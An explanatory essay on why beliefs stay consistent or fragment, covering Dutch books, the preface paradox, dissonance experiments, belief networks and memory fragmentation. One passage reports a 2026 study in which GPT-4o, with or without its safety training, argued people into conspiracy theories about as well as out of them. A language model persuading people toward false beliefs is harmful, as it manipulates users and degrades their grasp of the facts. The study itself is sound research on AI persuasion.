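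Easwaran and Stern apply both arguments to one example in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. In 2018 a man is 40% confident that a Mars rover will launch and 60% confident that it will land successfully, although it can't land without launching. A bookie offers him $45 to promise to pay her $100 if the rover launches. He accepts, because he values the promise at $40. She then sells him a ticket for $55 that pays $100 if the rover lands successfully, which he thinks is worth $60. He is now $10 down and can't win it back, because the ticket pays out only if he also owes her $100.

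| What happens | His Brier score | Brier score with 50% for each | His result from the bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rover lands | 0.52 | 0.50 | −$10 |
| It launches but fails to land | 0.72 | 0.50 | −$110 |
| It never launches | 0.52 | 0.50 | −$10 |

The two arguments rule out the same credences for different reasons. The bets show that his credences are a bad guide to action, while the Brier scores show that they are further from the truth than they need to be. Only the Brier score argument bears directly on whether accuracy requires consistency.

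The betting argument also has problems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses. The man could refuse to bet, or never meet a clever bookie. Or a generous bookie could take the other side of every bet, guaranteeing the man a profit. Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and points out that if a possible sure loss is a reason to be coherent, a possible sure gain looks like an equally good reason not to be. He solves this by supposing that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent people would then accept bets that guarantee a gain too, so incoherence would bring no special advantage. Ramsey and de Finetti regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. On that reading, the lost money is only a symptom of the fault, which is that the man's prices don't agree with one another.

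Both arguments also apply to changes in belief. Suppose a woman is 40% confident that a rover will launch and 30% confident that it will land. If all she learns is that it has launched, she should become 30/40, or 75%, confident that it will land. If she plans to adopt any other level of confidence, a bookie can profit from bets placed before and after the launch, and some other plan has higher expected accuracy.

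David Christensen objected in 1991 that this reasoning would also require different people to agree with each other. In his example, a husband is 25% confident of rain and his wife is 50% confident. A bookie bets with each of them at odds they think fair. If it rains, the husband loses $3 and the wife wins $2. If it stays dry, he wins $1 and she loses $2. Together they lose $1 either way, but nobody thinks a married couple must agree about the weather. Easwaran and Stern answer that coherence matters between people, or between one person's earlier and later selves, to the extent that they share an aim and can coordinate their choices. Both conditions usually hold for one person over time but not for two different people.

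### The preface paradox

Credences are numbers, but people also just believe things, and for plain belief the link between consistency and accuracy is weaker. David Makinson published the standard example, the preface paradox, in 1965. Suppose a historian's book makes 100 independent claims, and she has a well-founded credence of 0.99 in each. The probability that all of them are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

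Suppose an author writes a book of 100 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true. The expected number of errors is one, and there is a 63% chance of at least one. She writes in the preface that the book surely contains a mistake. If she believes that and also believes every claim in the book, her 101 beliefs can't all be true. In a book with 500 such claims, the probability of at least one error is 99.3%, so the statement in the preface is better supported than any single claim in the book.

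The figures depend on the claims being independent. If all 100 rested on a single archive that is either genuine or forged, the probability that they are all true could be as high as 0.99, and she would have no reason to expect a mistake.

Her credences of 0.99 in each of 100 independent claims and 0.63 in there being an error obey the laws of probability, so no other credences would be more accurate than hers in every possible case. The conflict appears only when she turns her credences into plain beliefs, and some philosophers conclude that plain belief is an old-fashioned notion that people would do better without.

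In *Dr. Truthlove*, Easwaran (2015) keeps plain belief but drops the requirement that all of a person's beliefs be consistent together, a proposal he developed with Fitelson. He awards R points for each true belief, subtracts W points for each false one, and gives zero for having no belief on a question. W is usually greater than R. Someone who believes both P and not-P always scores R − W, which is then negative, so she would do better with no belief about P. Valuing true beliefs therefore does require this much consistency.

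The result can change with three beliefs. Suppose a raffle has three tickets, exactly one of which will win, and that R is 1 and W is 1.5. Someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose is right twice and wrong once, so she scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 whichever ticket wins, whereas someone who suspends judgment on all three scores 0. The first person's beliefs are inconsistent, but she is certain to score higher than the second, and no other set of beliefs is certain to score higher than hers.

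Easwaran and Fitelson therefore replace consistency with the weaker rule that no alternative set of beliefs should be at least as accurate in every possible situation and more accurate in some. A set of beliefs passes if it could have come from coherent credences that give every possible situation some probability, where the person believes whatever has a credence above W/(R + W) and nothing below it. With R at 1 and W at 1.5, the threshold is 0.6, so the historian may believe all 100 of her claims and her preface too. The rule still forbids believing a claim and its negation, or believing one claim without believing what follows from it alone. But she may believe each of her claims without believing that they are all true together.

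How much inconsistency the rule allows depends on how heavily the believer weighs false beliefs against true ones. If a false belief lowers the score 99 times as much as a true one raises it, any inconsistent set of fewer than 100 beliefs is sure to score worse than having no beliefs on those questions. Larger inconsistent sets can still satisfy the rule.

Other philosophers, including Dana Nelkin and Sharon Ryan, have responded to the paradox by insisting that beliefs be consistent. They can point out that an inconsistent set is certain to contain a falsehood. But it isn't clear what the historian should do. If she gives up the belief in her preface, she ignores good evidence that books like hers contain mistakes. If she gives up one claim at random, her beliefs become consistent, but there is a 99% chance that the claim was true, and her remaining beliefs together imply that it is false.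 If she gives up all 100 claims, she can expect to lose 99 truths to avoid one error.

### Does consistency matter in itself?

Niko Kolodny has argued since 2005 that there is no reason to be consistent as such. He thinks the goal is to have true beliefs and avoid false ones, or at least to have beliefs that are likely to be true on the evidence. If a man believes both that his keys are in the car and that they aren't, the evidence can't support both beliefs, so at least one of them was already a mistake. The inconsistency is a sign of that mistake but isn't an additional mistake. In *The Real Myth of Coherence*, Kolodny accepts that rationality requires people's attitudes to match their own opinions about what they have reason to think, but he denies that they always have a reason to be rational in this sense.

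Easwaran agrees that truth is the only thing at stake, but he derives from it a rule about combinations of beliefs. The man can't infer from the rule against believing both P and not-P which belief to give up, or even that either one is badly supported on its own. Daoust (2020) thinks arguments of this kind support a narrower conclusion, that people ought to avoid being inconsistent, but not necessarily that they ought to be consistent. Cleo's credences illustrate why someone might separate the two claims. They don't have the fault that Ana's have, but this hardly counts in their favour when the parcel fails to arrive.

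Alex Worsnip argues that coherence is a part of rationality separate from responding well to evidence. He proposed that beliefs or other attitudes are incoherent if anyone who had them all clearly in view would be disposed to give at least one up. A colleague who notices that she believes the meeting is only in room 4 and also only in room 5 will drop one belief before checking anything. A person with a single false belief can have it clearly in view and feel no such pressure. Kolodny has to explain this difference some other way, perhaps as the effect of noticing that the evidence can't support both beliefs. But authors who write modest prefaces have all their beliefs in view and don't feel obliged to give any up. So the historian may not be incoherent by Worsnip's test, even though her beliefs are logically inconsistent.

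Kolodny seems right that consistency has no value of its own for someone who aims only at accuracy, because the accuracy arguments don't need to assume that it does. Consistency is still useful to such a person, because a contradiction shows there is a mistake to look for, as it did when the detective's witnesses disagreed.

Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, argues that it is generally better to reason from inconsistent beliefs than to make them all consistent or use only a consistent subset. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, which would make inconsistent beliefs useless as premises, but Johnston doesn't think people's reasoning has to follow classical logic in this way. Scientists think of a table as solid when they put a cup on it and as mostly empty space when they do physics, and they seem to need both ideas. Some contradictions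 aren't worth the effort of removing. In one of her examples, someone leaves a lecture with conflicting beliefs about welding technique but will never think about welding again. Johnston still thinks people have to resolve some contradictions before they can act.

Her case rests on examples rather than measurements, but a small calculation supports the same conclusion. Coherent credences must assign 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every contradiction. A student who cannot tell whether a long formula is a logical truth or a contradiction might reasonably give it a credence of 0.5, which is incoherent in either case and has a Brier loss of 0.25. If the student tossed a coin to choose between 0 and 1 instead, the loss would be equally likely to be 0 or 1, for an average of 0.50. The student can expect to do better than 0.25 only by working out the formula.

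## What keeps a human belief in place?

Someone who will never weld can live with contradictory beliefs about welding. Leon Festinger, an American social psychologist, thought that contradictions are harder to live with when they concern matters that affect people personally. In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), he proposed that people who notice a conflict among their "cognitions" (beliefs, attitudes and knowledge of their own behaviour) feel discomfort, which drives them to remove the conflict.

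Two beliefs can conflict without contradicting each other. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance*, describe Paul, who denounces animal cruelty at the dinner table while eating a steak. "I care about animals" and "I eat meat" can both be true, but each gives some reason to expect the other to be false. Paul could resolve the conflict by giving up meat, but it is easier to decide that ethically farmed meat doesn't really harm animals.

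A dieter who has just eaten a large meal has several ways out, according to Harmon-Jones, Harmon-Jones and Levy (2015), in *An Action-Based Model of Cognitive-Dissonance Processes*. He can tell himself that the meal was fantastic, that he doesn't need a diet, or that life is short and pleasure matters. Psychologists often write the amount of dissonance as a ratio:

dissonance = D / (D + C),

where D is the total importance of the cognitions that conflict with the behaviour and C is the total importance of those that fit it. If the diet has an importance of 3 and the taste of the food 1, the ratio is 0.75. If he persuades himself that the food was worth a 3, it falls to 0.5, and if he gives up the diet it falls to 0. He can do either without learning anything new about calories, so the mechanism pushes people towards consistency whether or not it makes them more accurate.

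The classic test is Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Students spent an hour on the same very dull tasks, such as turning pegs on a board. The experimenter then offered some of them $1, and others $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Later an interviewer asked the students how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. Those who hadn't lied gave an average rating of −0.45, those who lied for $20 gave −0.05, and those who lied for $1 gave +1.35. Theories of reward at the time predicted that the bigger payment would change more minds. Festinger's explanation was that $20 is a good enough reason to tell a small lie but $1 isn't, so the students paid $1 changed their opinion of the tasks to bring it closer to what they had said.

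Each group had only 20 students. Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. They asked people to write an essay against their own opinion, and either stressed that they were free to refuse or simply told them to write it. People who think they chose freely can't blame the experimenter, so they should feel more dissonance and change their attitude more. This design, called induced compliance, became the standard way to study dissonance.

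### The 2024 replication

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the induced-compliance experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their version on a 1983 experiment with 30 participants, ten in each group. They recruited 4,898 students and kept 3,822 for the main analysis. Most laboratories told students that their university was considering a large increase in tuition fees, and gave them up to five minutes to write arguments. One group wrote in favour of the increase after being reminded that they could refuse, and a second group was instructed to write in favour of it. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into.

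| Average rating | Wrote for the policy, free to refuse | Wrote for the policy, on instruction | Neutral essay, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier session | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

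Students who could refuse felt freer, but their attitudes were no different. The effect of choice on support was d = −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and 0.2 conventionally counts as small. In the 1983 experiment, d was 2.40. Students who wrote in favor of the policy did support it more than those who wrote a neutral essay, with a d of 0.26.

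Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, that this second result tends to support the core of dissonance theory. It might, but people who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for a fee increase may simply come across some good ones. Dissonance theory has the advantage of explaining why the essay writers felt conflicted. On the other hand, the writers who felt most conflicted ended up *less* favourable to the policy, which is the reverse of what one would expect if discomfort drives people to change their minds. (They reported their feelings after giving their opinion, so those who had come round may have remembered less conflict.)

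The effect was too small to overturn the belief. After writing in favour of higher fees, the average student was still firmly against them.

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the students who were told to write the essay still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt enough choice to produce dissonance. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (Pauer, Linne and Erb, 2024) reanalysed the data by reported choice instead of assigned group. Among those who wrote against their own view, only those who reported high choice moved towards the essay's position.

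In their reply, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) point out that nine earlier studies reported even more perceived choice in their low-choice groups and still found the expected effect. They also note that the correlation Pauer and colleagues found could have other causes. For example, a student who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel less free when writing in favour of them and be harder to persuade. Dissonance theory also doesn't explain why students in the neutral group who felt *more* choice changed their attitudes less.

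The experiment raised people's sense of choice by about two points without changing their attitudes, so it's unlikely that attitudes rise steadily with perceived choice. The data would fit a threshold of perceived choice that even the low-choice group had passed, but nobody had established one in advance. The older evidence that choice matters is also thin. Sleegers and colleagues list about a hundred earlier studies, none of which averaged more than 70 people per condition.

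The Harmon-Joneses returned to the subject in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a post carried by QOSHE. They argue that the 1983 article was an odd choice for a replication because only one of its two experiments worked. They also say that thousands of other experiments support the theory, including one that found a similar effect in the language model GPT-4o. The replication tested only one method, and its authors agree that it doesn't refute dissonance theory as a whole. But that method had produced some of the largest effects in the field, and many of the other experiments date from the same period, when samples were small.

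Experiments of this kind also can't show that consistency outweighs the facts. Whether fees *should* go up is partly a question of values, so a student who becomes slightly more favourable to an increase has not clearly become less accurate. For evidence that consistency can outweigh the facts, psychologists have usually cited a case in which a predicted flood didn't happen.

### When Prophecy Fails

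In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on December 21. She said the warning came from extraterrestrials, who would rescue her followers in flying saucers. Festinger and two colleagues, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe. According to their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), no saucer came, and early on the 21st Martin reported a new message, which said that her little group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been avoiding reporters now telephoned them. Festinger and his colleagues concluded that committed believers who support one another can keep a belief after it has been plainly refuted, and will try to recruit others because each new convert makes the belief look more reasonable.

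In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) examined Festinger's papers, including a newly unsealed box, and concluded that the book's central claims are false. The group was recruiting long before December 21. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, sent announcements to editors in the summer and autumn, and a UFO magazine printed them, although the book says apparently nobody published the first. Riecken's notes from December 18 describe "a great deal of proselytizing".

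The researchers also interfered. One observer faked messages from space. Martin called another, Riecken, "Brother Henry" and treated him as spiritually important. On the decisive night he mocked her first explanation for the missing saucers and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. Laughead answered that he had given up nearly everything and "I can't afford to doubt". His answer fits dissonance theory closely, but it was prompted by Riecken, who had helped develop the theory. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his own doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that.

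The group soon dissolved. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later taught as Sister Thedra, and her followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy or the message that replaced it. Kelly describes this as recanting. He found no formal recantation by Laughead or his wife Lillian, and the 1956 book reports that they were waiting for another saucer in May 1955. But he found no record of them promoting the failed prophecy afterwards. The files are now online, as Lyman notes in *The Spectator*, so other historians can check Kelly's reading.

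In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Aaron Gulyas, a historian who studies belief in UFOs, calls Kelly's focus on recruitment narrow. He thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became *more* committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. The article also describes Martin's retreat as closer to a reinterpretation than an admission of error. The Harmon-Joneses add that dissonance theory never predicted that a refuted belief would last forever. They cite a 1975 experiment in which Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God, and those who believed the article became more convinced of his divinity. But participants weren't randomly assigned to believe the article, so some other difference between those who believed it and those who didn't might explain the result.

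*When Prophecy Fails* can no longer support its conclusion, because the observers did so much to keep the group going. Other groups vary in how they respond to failed predictions. Kelly cites a study of a Baha'i group whose failed prediction left it smaller, less convinced and less enthusiastic. But Religion Watch's *Charismatic prophets show few signs of recanting after failed prophecies* reports that very few of the American prophets who made failed predictions about Donald Trump have taken them back.

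Martin stopped believing that a rescue would come on a particular date, but she still believed that beings from space send messages. No single day's events could refute that belief, and many of her other beliefs supported it.

### Beliefs that settle together

Several models describe how a group of beliefs can hold its members in place. The philosopher Paul Thagard published one of the first, a computer program called ECHO, in 1989. Each proposition in ECHO has an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). A positive link joins a hypothesis to whatever it explains, and a negative link joins propositions that contradict each other or compete. If several hypotheses are needed to explain something, each gets a weaker link, which favours simpler explanations. Observations also get a little support of their own, from a special unit that is always fully active. The program then updates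 all the activations again and again until they stop changing:

new activation = old activation × (1 − decay) + push from linked propositions.

Thagard used ECHO to model the dispute between Lavoisier, who explained burning by oxygen, and the chemists who explained it by a substance called phlogiston. ECHO accepted the oxygen theory, but Thagard had taken the evidence and explanations from Lavoisier's own attack on phlogiston, which was not a neutral source.

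A smaller network can be worked out by hand, using a simplified rule in the spirit of one that Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt proposed in 1998. Suppose Nadia has three beliefs about a planned tram line:

- A: The line will reduce traffic.
- B: The council is competent.
- C: The council's cost estimate is reliable.

Write +1 for a belief that she accepts and −1 for one that she rejects. A and B support each other with a strength of 1, as do A and C. B and C support each other with a strength of 2, since a competent council would probably get its costs right. A newspaper then reports that the estimate is far too low. If the report has strength e, the total fit of her beliefs is

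fit = AB + AC + 2BC − eC.

Suppose also that Nadia changes one belief at a time, and only if the change improves the fit.

| What Nadia accepts | Fit with no report | Fit with a weak report (e = 1) | Fit with a strong report (e = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| None of them | 4 | 5 | 8 |

With the weak report, rejecting all three beliefs gives the best fit. But Nadia starts by accepting all three, and giving up C alone would lower the fit from 3 to −1. Giving up A or B alone would also lower it, so she keeps all three. Her neighbour, who read the same report but started by rejecting all three, is just as stable. With the strong report, Nadia gives up C and the fit rises from 0 to 2. Without C, her belief in the council no longer fits, so she gives that up next. Then she gives up on the tram, although there was nothing about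 traffic in the newspaper.

The tipping point is e = 3. Two reports of strength 2 would therefore change her mind if she weighed them together, but neither would have any effect if she dismissed the first and forgot it before the second arrived.

Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon found signs of this kind of mutual adjustment in experiments published in 1999. Students first gave their opinions on several general points, such as whether an online message board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. Then they judged a lawsuit in which these points mattered. A company was suing an investor who had posted a damaging message about it. The evidence was balanced and the students divided over the verdict, but most were confident. When they rated the same points again, their opinions had shifted to support whichever verdict they had chosen. The shift began before they committed to a decision. Changing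 one fact, the investor's motive, also changed their opinions on points unrelated to motive.

These changes may not last, though. In later experiments, Simon, Holyoak and colleagues had people choose between two jobs. People came to like the features of their preferred job more and those of the other less, but much of this had faded when the researchers asked again. Making their preferences fit together seems to have helped people decide without permanently changing what they valued.

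Most people's opinions may also not be tied together very tightly. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse measured what he called constraint, or how well some of a person's opinions predict the others. The average correlation between positions on different domestic issues was 0.53 among candidates for the US Congress and 0.23 among ordinary citizens. A politician who changed her mind about one policy would have to reconsider several others, but many voters would not.

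The psychologist Jonas Dalege and colleagues use networks much like Nadia's, but with an element of chance. In their model, which they borrowed from the physics of magnets, the probability of a combination of beliefs is proportional to exp(β × fit), where β is larger for people who give the topic more attention. Under the weak report, accepting all three of Nadia's beliefs has a fit 4 points higher than accepting only A and B. If β is 1, the full set is about 55 times as probable. If β is 0.25, it is only 2.7 times as probable. The model therefore implies that people who care about trams should have consistent opinions that are hard to change, while other people's opinions should be less consistent and change more often. That could account for Converse's politicians and voters, though the politicians also had parties to tell them which opinions go together.

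### Do facts move people?

Nothing in Nadia's network would make evidence against the cost estimate strengthen her belief in it. But for some years, many people thought contrary evidence did strengthen political beliefs. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservative students who read a correction saying Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe it had them. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

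Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for it on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, participants read misleading claims by politicians on 52 issues, chosen because corrections seemed likely to backfire. Some also read a correction based on neutral data, and everyone then said what they believed about the facts. None of the 52 corrections backfired. On average, people who saw a correction moved towards the facts, including many whose own party's politicians had made the claim.

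Correcting a belief does not always change the attitudes related to it. In 2020 Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood reported experiments with fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims about crime and unemployment. The fact-checks made his supporters' beliefs about the figures more accurate but hardly changed how they felt about him. We would expect this if their beliefs about the figures and their support for Trump were only weakly linked. A supporter can accept that crime fell and still have plenty of other reasons to vote for Trump.

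Conspiracy theories look like a harder test, because a believer can treat missing evidence as part of the cover-up. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand studied such beliefs in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory to describe it and give the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Both groups rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

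After the conversations, belief in the conspiracy theories discussed fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. In the first experiment, about a quarter of the participants dropped below the midpoint of the belief scale. The conversations also slightly reduced belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned, which suggests the beliefs were linked. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true and none false. When people named a conspiracy that had really happened, the model didn't talk them out of believing it.

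In follow-up experiments from 2025, the conversations still changed participants' minds when they believed they were talking to a human expert, which suggests that the effect didn't depend on seeing a computer as impartial. The conversations stopped working when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using facts or evidence, so the model's patience alone was probably not enough.

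In a 2026 follow-up, Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued either for the theory or against it. With its safety training removed, it was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it, and the ordinary version gave similar results. Arguing against the theories worked better only when the model was told to stick to accurate information, which made it far less able to promote them. So people respond to evidence that looks good, and three rounds of conversation give them little chance to check it.

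### Updating or settled dispositions?

Two months is long for an experiment, but beliefs can last much longer. Sociologists have studied the same problem by asking the same people identical questions over several years.

Suppose Ines agrees with a statement in 2006 and disagrees in 2008, while Omar disagrees in 2006 and agrees in 2008. If people update their beliefs and keep the new ones until something else changes their minds, Omar should be more likely to agree in 2010, because his latest answer was "agree". But perhaps each person has a settled disposition and only the answers vary. For example, half the population might agree 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, year after year. Ines and Omar have each agreed once and disagreed once, so each is equally likely to belong to either half and has a 50% chance of agreeing in 2010, regardless of the order of their earlier answers.

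In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey turned this contrast into an equation:

expected third answer = a + b × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. φ is 1 under pure updating, because only the latest answer matters, and 0.5 under settled dispositions, because both earlier answers are equally useful. Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed Americans three times at two-year intervals between 2006 and 2014. For most questions, the results were closer to settled dispositions. Lasting change was more common for public behaviour and for issues prominent at the time, such as gay rights.

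Converse had also noticed that, on some issues, people's answers from 1956 predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their answers from 1958 did, although twice as much time had passed. If people had been changing their minds, the older answers should have predicted less well. He concluded that many of them had no real opinion and were answering more or less at random. Settled dispositions can also explain this pattern, without assuming that people have no opinions, since someone who agrees 80% of the time has a leaning.

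These results count against the idea that adults constantly revise their beliefs to fit the facts or their other beliefs. They are much weaker evidence about where the dispositions came from. A person might have formed hers at eighteen by reading carefully, or by agreeing with her friends. The survey questions were also mainly about values and habits, where there may be no factually correct answer. And people who never meet a good argument against a belief will seem settled even if such an argument would change their minds. Nobody in the survey spent three rounds discussing their reasons with a well-informed opponent, as Costello's participants did. It would be useful to know whether those participants still doubt their conspiracy theories after four years, or whether their answers have moved back toward their original views, as the job preferences did.

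### How soon the facts answer back

People revise some beliefs very quickly. If Mira expects the museum to be open at ten but arrives then and finds it locked, she will change her mind without needing to discuss it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuitions, agreed in 2009 on two conditions for trusting them. The expert must work in an environment with regular patterns and have had a good chance to learn them, which usually takes prompt and clear feedback.

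Kahneman compared anaesthetists, who usually see the effect of a wrong dose within minutes, with radiologists, who may never learn what happened to a patient whose scan they misread. Both groups may be equally intelligent and keen to be right, but events are much more likely to contradict the anaesthetists' mistaken beliefs. Weather forecasters also get quick feedback, since they find out every day whether it rained.

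Most beliefs studied in research on dissonance and belief networks get no such feedback. Nadia won't learn for years what the tram cost, and even then she may not be able to tell whether it reduced traffic, because she can't see what traffic would have been without it. Being wrong also has very little effect on her, since one voter seldom decides whether a tram line goes ahead. With so little outside pressure, even weak support from her other beliefs could keep her opinion in place. The same opinion would be less secure if she were the engineer who had to pay for the overrun.

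Facts can change a belief even when feedback is slow. The people in Costello's experiments had often held their theories for years, and specific evidence about the reasons they had given shifted their views. But somebody had to bring them that evidence. A driver who is wrong about her brakes will find out at the next junction, whereas a man who thinks the moon landings were faked may never experience anything that would be different if he were right.

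## How do people hold beliefs that contradict each other?

In 1982 the philosopher David Lewis described an inconsistency in his beliefs about Princeton. He had thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. If he was right about both directions, the street and the railway were at least 50 degrees from parallel, so the three beliefs couldn't all be true.

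Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how someone would behave if he believed that Nassau Street runs east-west, that the railway runs north-south, and that the two are parallel. If a stranger on Nassau Street asks him which way is north, he points across the street. On the train, he points along the tracks. In both places he thinks the street and the railway are parallel, and he walks at right angles to one to reach the other.

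It is hard to see how a single map with all three beliefs on it could produce this behaviour. No possible town matches such a map, so it gives him no particular direction to point in, and we might expect him to point at random or give up. His behaviour makes sense if he has two maps. The street and the railway both run east–west on the map he uses in the street, and both run north–south on the one he uses on the train. Each map is consistent, so each can guide him. Lewis explained himself in the same way, writing that a body of belief like his appears "now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

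Lewis doesn't seem to have changed his mind each time he boarded the train, because he learned nothing new at the station and his old opinion came back when he returned to the street. Egan also borrows a case from Robert Stalnaker that a change of mind can't explain, because the person uses both opinions at the same time. Ron is a shrewd chess player who can't put his strategy into words. He plays his own game expertly while sincerely giving terrible advice to his classmates.

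### Access that depends on the task

People often have information they can use for one purpose but not for another. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately answers that she is the person in 23-H, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't think of the name. Similarly, a phone book contains every number in the neighbourhood, but a reader who has only a number must search hundreds of pages for the name.

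Elga and Rayo represent people like Jack with an access table, in which each row pairs a situation with the information that the person can use immediately in it. With invented credences, a table for Lewis might look like this:

| Situation | The street runs east–west | The railway runs north–south | They are parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Nassau Street | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| On the train | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

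The credences in each row are probabilistically coherent, and in each situation Lewis does whatever has the highest expected value given the credences in that row. A single row with 0.95 in every column would be incoherent. At most two of the three claims can be true, so coherent credences in them add up to at most 2, and these would add up to 2.85.

Failing to use a belief is different from contradicting it. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a power cut turned off the television, and went upstairs to check email on the computer. The friend knew that computers need electricity, but probably didn't connect this with the power cut, rather than believing that the power was both on and off.

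### Separate memory stores

An access table doesn't specify how the brain makes information available. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) propose that each fragment is a separate memory store, and that people normally search and update one store at a time, which is why contradictions between stores can last. A belief can also have copies in several stores, so someone who gives it up in one may still have it in another.

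Bendaña and Mandelbaum contrast this with the view that beliefs form a single web, in which any change leads to adjustments everywhere else. If that were so, people would stop using a claim in all their reasoning once they learned it was false, and an irrelevant change of setting wouldn't affect what they remembered. They would also be most reluctant to give up mathematical beliefs, because so many other beliefs depend on them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum predict the opposite on all three points, and expect people to cling hardest to the beliefs with the most copies, such as the belief that they are good people.

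In an experiment that Johnson and Seifert published in 1994, participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. According to the fifth, there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started. The next message corrected this. Ten minutes later, 90% of the participants who had seen the correction still referred to the paint or gas when they answered questions about the fire. One explained the toxic fumes as "Burning paint". Yet more than 90% of these participants could also recall the correction.

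The participants could have kept the claim about the paint in one store and the correction in another, which would explain this. But they had to write an answer and had no other explanation for the fumes, so they may have named the paint without believing it was the cause.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite a study by Vul and Pashler in which people estimated quantities, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then guessed again either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess alone, and the benefit was greater after the delay. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that people consult different stores on different occasions. But averaging would also help if people drew both guesses at random from a single range of plausible answers, because random errors partly cancel out.

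Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence from "choice blindness" is weaker. In one experiment, participants agreed that an action can be morally permissible even if it might harm the innocent. The experimenters then secretly changed "permissible" to "forbidden", and some participants defended the altered statement. They conclude that these participants believed both statements. But participants who didn't notice the switch may have improvised a defence of what they thought they had said.

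### How fragments could protect a fallible believer

Egan argued in 2008 that fragmentation can benefit people and isn't only a result of their limited memory and attention. As Elga and Rayo note, he suggested that it might be practically indispensable for anyone whose senses are sometimes wrong but produce beliefs immediately.

For example, suppose a woman has a credence of 0.001 that there is a zebra in her garden. One evening she sees what looks like a zebra. Her eyes would give her this impression 99% of the time if a zebra were there, and 0.1% of the time if not. By Bayes's theorem, her credence should rise to

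(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.50.

But if her eyes make her certain that there is a zebra, and she has only one body of belief, she has to adjust everything else she believes to fit. She may conclude, for example, that a zoo has lost an animal. Updating by Bayes's theorem can never lower a credence of 1, so she could not correct the belief this way if it were wrong. If the new belief affects only one fragment, another fragment still has the old credence of 0.001, and she can use it to correct the mistake.

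The argument depends on perception producing beliefs directly. A person who perceived only that something *looked* like a zebra could reach 0.50 with a single body of belief. Experiments by the psychologist Dan Gilbert suggest that people start by believing whatever they understand and reject it only afterwards, with effort, but Bendaña and Mandelbaum acknowledge that this is controversial. Fragments also help only if the woman eventually compares them; otherwise, she may go on avoiding her garden.

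### Do fragments explain anything?

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that fragments only redescribe what they are supposed to explain, and he doubts that they match any real division in the mind. Whether someone recalls a fact depends on factors such as how recently she last recalled it and whether anything reminds her of it. She might fail to name Oregon's capital but remember it when she sees "Sal_". Different things can remind her of two facts in the same memory system, so she can use one and miss the other without any barrier between them.

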